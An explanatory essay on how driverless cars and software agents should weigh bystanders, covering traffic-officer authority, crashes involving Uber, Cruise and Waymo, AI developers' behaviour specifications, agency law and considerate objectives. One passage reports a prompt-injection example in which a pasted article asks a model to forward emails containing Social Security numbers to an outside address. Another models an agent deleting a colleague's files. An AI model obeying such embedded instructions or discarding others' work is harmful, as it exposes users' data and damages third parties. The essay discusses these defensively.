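A car should heed a stranger's shout of "Stop!" because it is good evidence of danger, but a driver who can see that the road is clear may discount it. That is not a sufficient reason to drive past the raised hand of a firefighter directing traffic. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. This is useful in traffic control because the firefighter may know that an ambulance is about to reverse out of an alley, and her plan works only if every driver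 follows it, including those who think they know better.

An official's power to direct traffic has limits, which often depend on what the official is wearing or holding. California requires drivers to obey an adult crossing guard who is wearing the official insignia and helping someone cross near a school. In Britain, a uniformed school crossing patrol can require drivers to stop by showing the prescribed sign, but cannot order them to drive on.

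An automated car could estimate whether someone has authority the same way it estimates intentions. Suppose that 60% of the people who stand in a junction and wave at cars are authorised to do so. Of the authorised people, 95% wear a recognisable uniform, and 5% of the others wear something the software mistakes for one. Seeing a uniform then raises the probability that the person is authorised from 0.6 to 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.02), or about 0.97. Flashing lights nearby, a traffic wand or other drivers obeying the person would raise it further.

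Whether 0.97 is enough depends on the signal. Suppose that ignoring a genuine order to stop does 100 units of harm, and stopping for an impostor does 1. The car should then stop if the chance that the person has authority is more than about 1%. If the order is to drive through a red light, the harms are reversed, and the car needs 99% certainty before it obeys. But if an ambulance is stuck behind the car, refusing a genuine order might do 20 units of harm, which lowers the threshold to 83%. At 0.97, the car should wait at the light on an ordinary day but drive through slowly to let the ambulance pass.

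If a car stops for almost anyone who raises a hand, pranksters can hold it up, and so can people who want to harass its passenger. A more reliable channel would help. From July 2026, a California law, Assembly Bill 1777, lets emergency officials send an operator an electronic message marking out an area, and the operator has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. Such a message is much harder to fake than a wave if the system checks who sent it. But it cannot replace the wave, because two minutes is a long time for an ambulance crew, and officials cannot use a map boundary to tell one car to reverse three metres.

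### Interference with first responders

Neither channel worked for emergency crews in Austin, Texas, in the early hours of 1 March 2026, after a gunman opened fire near a beer garden on West Sixth Street. Four people died, including the gunman, and 15 others were injured. The Austin Chronicle reports that a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes after the first emergency call and blocked an ambulance, which had to take another route. City officials said this did not affect patients' care.

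Minutes later, four or five Waymos were stopped at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. For several minutes, firefighters and police used hand signals to direct the cars south, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance. Operators were expected to keep their cars about 1,000 feet (300 metres) from a major emergency, but an ambulance commander said the area Waymo closed off was much smaller.

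A police lieutenant, William White, told the city's committees that driverless cars had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023, and that they were "complying more with traffic signals" than with officers. Obeying the signals can't fully explain the queue at Guadalupe, because the light must have turned green several times. One possibility is that the people trying to move the cars were also keeping them still, because a planner designed to avoid pedestrians treats an officer waving in the road primarily as a pedestrian.

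Other responders had similar trouble. In October 2025 a Waymo entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with pressurised water. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) repeats local reports that another Waymo partly blocked fire engines heading for a burning apartment building in Dallas in late May. Austin's public dashboard had logged 248 incidents of all kinds involving automated vehicles since 2023, but nobody has independently verified the submissions it relies on.

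On 8 July Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to every developer of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of cars interfering with first responders (NHTSA, 2026). The cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergencies are rare "edge cases". He told the companies to concentrate on fixing the problem and said the agency would meet them by the end of the month to hear their solutions.

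Morrison named no company or incident, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) described him as clearly referring to Waymo, which declined to comment. After the shooting, Waymo had told the Austin Chronicle that it had answered the city's questions and given officials a detailed, confidential account, including planned improvements. It sent nobody to the public meeting in April where the responders described that night.

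The letter had little legal force of its own. It is a self-described "call to action" and contains no test that a car must pass, such as a time limit for obeying a hand signal. Morrison pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail, but Axios noted that it was unclear how his agency would punish a company for doing so. At that point NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation into the problem. Texas had moved sooner. Its new rules require operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

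Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, filed a recall eight days after the letter. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), an empty Zoox car drove into heavy smoke on 20 June. The smoke hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Nobody was hurt. By 15 July, Zoox had updated the software in all 105 affected cars to improve how they detect and respond to smoke. The letter can't fully explain the recall, because Zoox had been discussing the event with NHTSA since June and decided on the recall the day before Morrison wrote.

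The agency is also developing national competency standards for automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, released with the letter. TTNews' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the agency hopes to finish them before the current presidential term ends in January 2029.

Waymo's problems with officials continued into the autumn. On 6 November the California Highway Patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280, near San Francisco, while a crew cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes how a Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars, hesitated, and went back into line after officers closed the gap. Hogan says this kind of roadblock is confusing the first time you meet one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. He had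 no rule for the situation, but he inferred that an officer weaving across the lanes wanted everyone to stay back.

Waymo had already worked on a similar problem. Its June recall concerned freeway construction zones, and the software update also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when the cars detected that they might be in such a zone, according to NHTSA's recall report (2026). Clearing debris is not construction, so that improvement may not have applied.

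California's Department of Motor Vehicles then ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, according to *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026). It also cited three cars that had driven into restricted construction zones and called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country. Days later it filed the recall over manually directed junctions, where, according to Rivers, its cars had failed to *stay stopped* for police hand signals, the opposite of the mistake in Austin.

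## Why have driverless cars harmed people outside them?

Driverless cars have blocked ambulances and edged past police lines, usually without injuring anyone, but they have also hit people. Investigators have examined three of those crashes closely enough to show where the car's loop of perceiving, predicting, planning and acting failed or may have failed.

| Crash | Where the failure lay | What happened |
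|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Perceiving, predicting and planning | The software kept relabelling a woman in the road, never forecast her path, and could not brake hard |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Understanding what had just happened | The software misread a collision with a woman, and the car pulled over with her underneath |
| Santa Monica, 2026 | Possibly planning | The car braked promptly for a child once she was visible, but may have approached too fast |

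### Tempe, March 2018

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the road was dry and the street lights were on. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a human operator in the driver's seat.

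The software had plenty of warning. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB's finding that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path". Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot* describe the rest of the sequence.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
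|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changed its label for her several times, between "vehicle", "other" and so on, and restarted its tracking each time |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer round her as a stationary object, though she was already partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and dropped that plan |
| 0.2 | Alerted the operator, who took the wheel |

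The system failed to predict Herzberg's path in large part because it restarted its tracking each time it gave her a new label. A system works out which way an object is moving by comparing its positions over time, so an object with no history appears to be standing still. At an ordinary walking pace, Herzberg would have covered nearly eight metres towards the car's path in 5.6 seconds, but each new label erased the record of that movement.

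A steady label of "pedestrian" might not have saved her either, because Uber had not designed its system to expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk. In Bayesian terms, the prior probability of crossing there was zero, which no evidence could raise. Had the prior been one in a thousand, two independent cues, each 50 times as likely from someone crossing as from someone not crossing, would have raised the probability of crossing to 0.71. A small prior would also have been more realistic, because the nearest crosswalk was 360 feet (110 metres) away and, as Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) notes, pedestrians had crossed at that spot before.

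Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because both behaved erratically, so the planner could only slow the car gently and alert the operator. At 40 mph, a car covers 100 metres in 5.6 seconds. It needs about 32 metres to stop if the brakes take half a second to start working and then slow it at 7 metres per second squared. Even if the car had been only 1.2 seconds from impact, braking this way would have cut its speed at impact to about 27 mph.

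That left the operator as the only real safeguard. She was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. But less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one. The unit running the tests also had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan. A company that switches off emergency braking and relies on one person to stay alert through long, uneventful stretches should expect that person's attention to lapse eventually.

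Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is Uber's own estimate, but it is plausible because a car at 40 mph travels more than twice the distance it needs to stop in four seconds.

### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, threw her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked hard but hit her too, and she ended up underneath. After stopping, it moved towards the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

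Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. Carrier Management (2024) reports that Exponent found the car had failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own location. Exponent concluded that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, according to a passage quoted in Davina News' *GM Cruise probe finds poor leadership at center of accident response*. The car therefore moved to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop and staying put.

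Pulling over is good practice after a minor scrape, because a car left in a live lane can cause another crash. Here the car carried out the manoeuvre as designed, but it had wrongly treated the collision as a minor scrape. It needed an estimate of where the woman had gone. If sensors detect a person directly in front of a car, the car hits something, and nobody is then visible nearby, the person is most likely against the bodywork or under the car, where the sensors have a poor view.

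Even a small chance that someone is trapped under the car can justify staying still. Suppose that driving over a trapped person does 1,000 units of harm and blocking a lane for a few minutes does 1. The car should then move only if that chance is below 0.1%.

But a car should not always stay still after a crash. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked and ran over his right foot at 4 mph. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reports that the car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. The foot was not broken. The article speculates that Waymo's engineers had studied the Cruise crash and made their cars more reluctant to move. Staying still would have been right in San Francisco, but in Scottsdale the car needed to get off the boy's foot, so a car has to work out where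 the injured person is or quickly find someone who can tell it.

### What Cruise told regulators

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, largely because of what the company did after the crash. According to Cruise's account of the order, the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

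The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to send regulators the full 45-second video. Only part of it got through because of "internet connectivity issues", according to Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024). Even if the connection was to blame, it doesn't excuse the silence, because anyone at the meeting could have said that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Quinn Emanuel called it "fundamentally flawed" to assume that a video relieves a company of its duty to fully inform regulators.

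Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The woman received a settlement of more than $8 million.

Luu, who published a condensed version of the Quinn Emanuel report, argues that the conduct the report condemns is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most big ones. If so, there is more reason to worry, because pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot opt out of encountering the cars of a company they distrust. They depend on regulators, who may know only what the company chooses to tell them.

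### Santa Monica, January 2026

A Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica at about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and was empty. It turned left onto 24th Street and passed five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth, on the side facing away from the Waymo, and hurried across the street between that vehicle and a large Chevrolet SUV. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

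Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, the company estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so the difference could well have spared her a serious injury. The figures are also physically reasonable. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the figures imply that the human would start braking about 0.3 seconds after the computer.

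NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the agency's investigation, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles in the area. The agency is investigating whether the car showed "appropriate caution" in the seconds before she appeared, given how near it was to a school at drop-off time. It is also examining whether the cars keep to speed limits around schools. This one was within the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph zone had ended only 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

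Based on Waymo's own numbers, the approach speed appears to have mattered a great deal. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount, which here was at least 17² − 6², or 253. A car braking equally hard from the same point would therefore have stopped before reaching her if it had been travelling at √253 mph (15.9 mph) or less.

This estimate is rough, because Waymo's speeds are rounded and a slower car would have met the girl at a slightly different point in her run. It still shows that Waymo's comparison with a human driver leaves out the driver's choice of speed. Waymo imagines a human in "this same situation", which presumably includes passing the queue at 17 mph, but a careful parent who had just dropped a child at the school might have been driving at 12 mph.

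Even if Waymo is right that its car reacted better than a person could have, NHTSA may still find that the car should have been going more slowly. Neither agency has published a conclusion. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* quotes both a parent from a safe-streets group who thinks more Waymos would make the streets safer for children and Teamsters leaders who want the company's permit suspended indefinitely.

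### Inferring people who are out of sight

The usual methods of predicting whether a pedestrian will cross could not have helped the girl. A typical predictor needs half a second of video of a pedestrian, and Waymo's figures imply that its car braked for only about 0.7 seconds before hitting her. Only cues from the surroundings could have made the car slow down earlier.

It was drop-off time, the car had just stopped at the school, other children were about, and any of the vehicles lined up nearby might have been carrying a pupil. Together, these cues raised the probability that a child would come out of a gap between the vehicles, though none of them revealed a particular child.

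Slowing from 17 to 10 mph along a 30-metre queue would add just under three seconds to the trip. If hitting a child is as bad as a year of delay, which surely understates the harm, slowing is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of a collision by more than about one in 11 million. Slowing may well reduce the risk by less than that beside a row of parked cars on an empty street at night, but very probably reduces it by more beside a queue outside a school at 8:30 in the morning.

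The estimated probability of a child running out should also fall gradually with distance from the school, because a child is about as likely to run out 12 metres beyond the sign that ends the speed zone as 12 metres before it. A car that uses the posted limit to estimate the danger will speed up too soon.

Engineers cannot learn these probabilities from the standard crossing datasets, which label pedestrians who are visible in the footage. They would need counts of how often people emerge from behind vehicles in different places and at different hours. A large fleet could collect those counts by recording everyone who steps out from behind something, including the great majority its cars never come close to hitting.

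### Waymo's record as a whole

Three crashes can show how systems fail but not how often. On frequency, the figures favour Waymo strongly.

| Estimate | Driverless miles | Crashes involving pedestrians | Expected at the human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to December 2025 | 170.7 million | 5 | 66 | 92% fewer |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |
| *Rise of the machines*, 2021–2024 | About 50 million | 1 | About 4 | 76% fewer |

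The first two rows count crashes that injured someone. The third counts crashes serious enough to report to the police.

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police records and traffic counts in the areas where its cars operate. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the benchmark upwards, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

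The result holds under some obvious checks. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the 93 expected crashes in Waymo's latest figures would fall to about 63, and the seven actual crashes would still be 89% fewer. Seven is a small number, but the usual 95% range for a count of seven is about 3 to 14, which is between 84% and 97% fewer than the 93 expected. By Waymo's criteria, the Santa Monica crash should be one of the seven.

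Independent evidence that driverless cars are safer for pedestrians is much weaker. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds, which is a solid result. Its pedestrian estimate rests on a single Waymo crash, with an uncertainty range from 97% fewer crashes than human drivers to 69% more. It found no reduction in cyclist crashes, though based on only three. Waymo's much larger and more recent count shows 86% fewer cyclist injuries.

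Critics also object to the human benchmark. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. Waymo takes its benchmark from the same areas, which largely resolves this concern for the cities it serves but doesn't show how the cars would do elsewhere. A harder objection is that the benchmark is an average that includes drunk and distracted drivers. The IIHS researchers themselves say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. That is fair, but it leaves open whether its cars meet the British standard of a "careful and competent" driver.

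Deaths are too rare to show much about whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. In a video quoted in 2024 by The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, Koopman compared companies' claims to be safer than human drivers to declaring victory after the first mile of a marathon. Waymo has since driven many times further, so his objection is now much weaker for injuries, but not yet for deaths.

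Cruise's history is a better reason for caution. In spring 2023 Cruise said its cars had caused 92% fewer collisions than human drivers in a ride-hailing service, a figure based on about five million miles. The dragging happened a few months later. A record made up mostly of ordinary collisions is weak evidence of how a car will act in a rare situation it has not yet met. Waymo's totals also pool many versions of its software, so a bad update could take months to show up in them. The totals cover only Waymo, and no other company publishes enough mileage for a comparison.

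Individual crash reports are consistent with the totals. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The Santa Monica crash was the only one in which a moving Waymo hit another vehicle or a pedestrian and was plausibly partly to blame. Most of Waymo's other possible mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

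### What crash rates leave out

One of those stops led to a crash that the company's statistics leave out. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not cleared to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. About two minutes later an SUV steering round it collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet (4.6 metres) onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. The crash is not counted because nothing touched the Waymo. Human drivers are counted the same way in police data, so the company's comparison between the two is fair, but it misses some of the harm on both sides.

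Crash statistics usually leave out encounters that don't end in a collision. They don't include the toddler who fell in front of a Waymo in Noe Valley, or a student whom a car narrowly misses while passing a stopped school bus. They also don't include an encounter that San Francisco officials watched on video in 2023, in which a Cruise car accelerated towards two women and two children in a crosswalk, braked briefly, and then swerved round them.

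Crash rates can also fall because people find the cars frightening and keep out of their way. A fleet that made elderly pedestrians wait at the kerb until every car had passed would look very safe. A total of seven crashes is also too small to divide usefully by age or disability, so it can't show whether the cars protect children or wheelchair users as well as everyone else.

Attempts to count close calls have so far relied on complaints. San Francisco's transport agency logged 877 incidents involving driverless cars in 2023. The monthly count peaked at 200 in August and fell to 10 in November, after Cruise's cars left the streets. A 2026 CNN investigation, summarised by SFist, found hundreds of alleged incidents across several cities, including close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and people in wheelchairs. Waymo responded that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions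 of rides.

Neither side's figures are conclusive. People are more likely to report a robotaxi behaving strangely than a careless human driver, and nobody keeps a comparable log of human drivers' near-misses. But many close calls with robotaxis are never reported to the city, and a tiny fraction of millions of rides could still mean many frightened people.

The cars' own sensors provide better evidence. They record how near each pedestrian came and how hard the car braked. The PSI researchers' year of recordings from 110 ordinary drivers shows that a baseline for human drivers can be collected too. Companies have been reluctant to share such data from their cars with San Francisco, citing trade secrets and riders' privacy. Arizona legislators proposed a bill requiring companies to report near-misses to regulators, but it did not advance.

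## How should software agents weigh people who give them no instructions?

A driverless car can hurt only people near it, and traffic law already covers much of how it must treat them. A software agent can email a stranger, cancel someone's booking or delete a colleague's files from another continent, and there is no comparable set of rules for it to follow. The closest equivalents are the documents in which AI developers describe how their models should behave.

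### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic wants Claude to still care about people it doesn't work for. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of a negotiation, in which Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side "but without representing their interests". If Claude is selling a user's car, for instance, it should not deny that the car has been in a crash, but it need not reveal that the user would accept £500 less.

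Harm to a third party also limits what a principal can ask for. The constitution ranks being ethical above being helpful, so ethics should generally win when the two conflict. Businesses that build on Claude get the benefit of the doubt for odd instructions, as a manager would from a new employee, but less of it the more harm an instruction could do. Under the constitution, when a user's wishes conflict with the wellbeing of third parties, Claude should act like a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes that protect others.

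None of this determines how much a bystander's loss should count against a user's gain. Askell and Carlsmith mostly prefer judgment to rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw, and they accept that judgment is less predictable. That unpredictability also affects bystanders. A pedestrian can learn that cars stop at red lights, but someone who gets an email from Claude has no simple rule for predicting how it will treat them.

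OpenAI relies more on a chain of command. Its *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced, ranked instructions by source. OpenAI's own rules came first, then the application developer's, then the user's. Text quoted by a user and output from tools had no authority by default.

In that version, the model still had to consider third parties' likely goals and preferences when it interpreted an instruction, and to favour methods that disrupted them as little as possible. But it was not supposed to approach them uninvited. If a user was having trouble with a peer, the model could suggest how to talk to the peer, but it was never to message the peer on its own initiative.

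That rule protects the peer from interference but also rules out the most direct way to find out what the peer wants. The same version barred models from enforcing law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. A model that found its user cheating a customer could refuse to help, but it was not supposed to report the user on its own initiative.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the guidance is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, and minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action.

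Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the chain of command is fundamentally the same. However, the section on controlling side effects has moved from root level, where neither developers nor users could override it, to user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. The 2025 preference for sparing non-users disruption was part of that section, so bystanders may now depend more on the user's goodwill. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an assessment by Opus, an AI model, that it makes no functional difference given what users could already do.

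Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has kept firm limits where it thinks people need protection. She also reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the rulebook.

The new version lists manipulation by third parties as a main source of risk. An agent should therefore treat a stranger who writes to it considerately, while recognizing that the stranger may be an attacker.

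### A request as evidence

An agent can consider a stranger's message without obeying it. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to treat them as information. Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to act on its principals' guidance. The same applies to what Claude receives from subagents, to which it delegates parts of a task, even if they are other copies of Claude.

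In one of OpenAI's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. Its last line is a request to search the user's email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward any matches to an outside address. The model should draft the summary, point out the strange request and send nothing unless the user asks again. The request is poor evidence of what the user wants, because somebody has probably tampered with the text.

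Most third parties are more like the colleague whose meeting has moved from Thursday to Friday. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.7 probability that Friday suits him, and he replies that it doesn't. Suppose also that people send such a reply 80% of the time when the day doesn't suit them, and 5% of the time when it does, perhaps because they would rather skip the meeting. Bayes' rule then lowers the probability that Friday suits him to 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.24), or about 0.13.

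The objection makes the colleague's wishes much clearer, but it doesn't determine what the agent should do. The user may still want to meet on Friday because a client is free only then. Even if the colleague writes "cancel the meeting" and there is no doubt that he means it, the decision still belongs to the user. The agent should pass on the objection without being told to, since a user who wants a successful meeting would presumably want to know about it.

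How much evidence a statement provides depends on what the speaker stands to gain. Suppose a seller tells a shopping agent that he won't accept less than £500. If 30% of sellers would actually refuse a lower offer, 95% of those sellers say so, and 80% of the others make the same claim as a bluff, his statement raises the probability that he would refuse a lower offer only from 30% to 34%.

If a shop refuses to sell, or a colleague refuses to open his calendar to the agent, the refusal withholds a permission the agent needs, as well as giving evidence of what they want. The agent still lacks that permission, however sure it is that they would agree if they thought about it. They can refuse because they control the goods and the calendar, but this gives them no say over the rest of the agent's task.

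Requests for restraint also need less checking than requests for action. Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude can be less wary of unverified instructions when they ask it to be more cautious. They are discussing text that may falsely claim to come from a business or from Anthropic, but the same reasoning applies to bystanders. If the sender is lying, obeying "please stop emailing me" usually does little damage, but "please send me the customer list" could do a great deal. A driverless car likewise needs much less proof of authority to stop for a raised hand than to follow a wave through a red light.

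### What agency law adds

Human agents caused these problems long before software did, and courts developed rules to protect the people who dealt with those agents. Riedl and Desai describe how the main rules work.

- *Disclosure.* If an agent with authority reveals that it is buying for someone else, the contract is between the seller and that principal. If it conceals the principal's existence, the seller can treat the agent as the buyer and sue it for the price.
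- *Apparent authority.* A company may give an employee a senior title, a business card and purchase orders bearing her name. A seller can rely on those signs, and the company may have to honour the deal even if it never authorised the purchase.
- *Warranty of authority.* Someone who acts as an agent is assumed to promise that they have the authority to do so. If they don't, and the seller loses money as a result, the seller can sue them.

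These rules place the risk of a misunderstanding on the principal or the agent, who can prevent it more easily than the seller can. Without them, a principal could keep the good bargains and disown the bad ones, and sellers would stop dealing with agents.

This scheme doesn't fully suit software, because a program has no money and no fear of being sued. If a user authorises a human agent to spend $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may owe the extra $50. When the agent is a program, the user, the developer or the seller has to bear that loss.

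Riedl and Desai think existing online payment systems will deal with much of this. A card company confirms that the buyer can pay, and it can often reverse a purchase that the user says the agent had no authority to make. Reversals are less reassuring for sellers than for users, because sellers may already have shipped the goods.

Payment checks also don't help when an agent causes harm before anyone checks who sent it. For example, some bots reserve restaurant tables and resell the bookings. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and perhaps no one to charge. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to treat disclosure as part of honesty, so that an agent reveals that it is an AI and whom it represents. The restaurant could then turn away resellers but accept an agent's booking for a regular customer.

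This would also help the colleague with the meeting, since he could at least complain to the right person. But agency law is less useful to people who never chose to deal with an agent. If an agent deletes a stranger's files, the relevant law is mostly tort, the law of wrongful injury. Under tort law, a human agent generally can't escape liability by saying that the principal ordered the act.

Riedl and Desai's complaint that computer science leaves out third parties fairly describes how developers first trained chatbots, which had few ways of affecting anyone outside the conversation. It is too sweeping for the whole field, because researchers had already built courteous cars, and others had proposed more general ways to make a system consider bystanders.

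### Adding other people's welfare to the objective

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, start from the fact that no objective lists everything an agent should avoid. They work with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their remedy is to add a term for how well other people will be able to do afterwards. In simplified form:

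total = α₁ × agent's own reward + α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(s)

Here s is the situation when the agent finishes, and V(s) is the reward another person can expect to collect from then on if V correctly describes their goal. The agent usually isn't sure what that goal is, so it averages over the possibilities using their probabilities, P(V). The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own task and other people's expected rewards count.

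This lets an agent avoid harms that nobody thought to prohibit. It needs no rule against blocking a doorway if it can predict that someone else will want to walk through. The researchers tested the idea in gridworlds, which are simple maps on which a program moves from square to square. Changing the weights produced behaviour ranging from self-centred to selfless.

Suppose a user asks a software agent for more space on a shared drive. Plan A deletes a colleague's old working files, which benefits the user by 10 and harms the colleague by 6, because she will have to recreate them. Plan B compresses the files, which frees less space, so it benefits the user by 8 and harms the colleague by 1. Let w be the weight the agent gives the colleague's welfare, with the user's weight set at 1.

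- Plan A scores 10 − 6w.
- Plan B scores 8 − w.
- Plan B is better when 5w is more than 2, so when w is above 0.4.

If there is only a 50% chance that she still needs the files, plan A's average harm to her falls to 3 and its score becomes 10 − 3w. Plan B is then better only if w is above 1, so the agent would have to give her interests more weight than its own user's.

| Chance that plan A costs her 6 | Plan B is better if w is above |
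|---|---|
| 100% | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 40% | 1.43 |
| One in six or less | No weight is high enough |

Agents generally know much more about their users than about anyone else, so many of the harms they might do to strangers will seem uncertain and count for less when the agent averages over the possibilities. Uncertainty therefore puts a bystander at a disadvantage even if the agent gives her interests a generous weight.

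The agent can ask her whether she needs the files. With w at 0.7 and a 50% chance of harm, deleting the files (plan A) scores 7.9 and compressing them (plan B) scores 7.3, so an agent that doesn't ask will delete them. If it asks first and gets a truthful answer, it can compress the files if she needs them (7.3) and delete them if she doesn't (10), for an average of 8.65. Asking therefore raises the average score by 0.75, which probably outweighs the trouble of sending a message. But an agent with w below 0.4 has no reason to ask, because it would delete the files whatever she answered.

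Archiving the files somewhere else might be better still, since the agent could undo it. In a similar example from the 2025 Model Spec, a user asks for an email clean-up, and the model offers to archive old promotional messages instead of deleting them.

Considerate objectives are difficult to use mainly because the numbers are hard to get. In a gridworld, a researcher can give the agent a reasonable list of what others might want. On a shared drive, the agent would have to guess what each file is for, and to guess well it might have to read the colleague's documents, which would itself be a harm. Adding the values together also assumes that 6 for her and 10 for the user are on the same scale, and no measurement can settle whether they are. Finally, a term that covers only the final situation leaves out harm along the way, such as the disruption from sending forty emails to ask people what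 they would like.

Later work shows how easily researchers can overlook outsiders. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) point out in *Epistemic Side Effects* that researchers had concentrated on physical changes, such as broken vases, and neglected changes to what people know or believe. An agent that moves a shared file without telling anyone has damaged nothing, but a colleague who looks in the old place may conclude that the file is gone.

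In *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner study assistants designed to increase a person's *empowerment*, meaning how much control they have over their surroundings. In gridworlds with two people, helping one of them could substantially reduce the other's control and reward, even though the aim appears safe because the assistant doesn't need to know the person's goals. Having the assistant count both people's empowerment lessened the problem but left the user somewhat worse off.

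### Inferring preferences from surroundings

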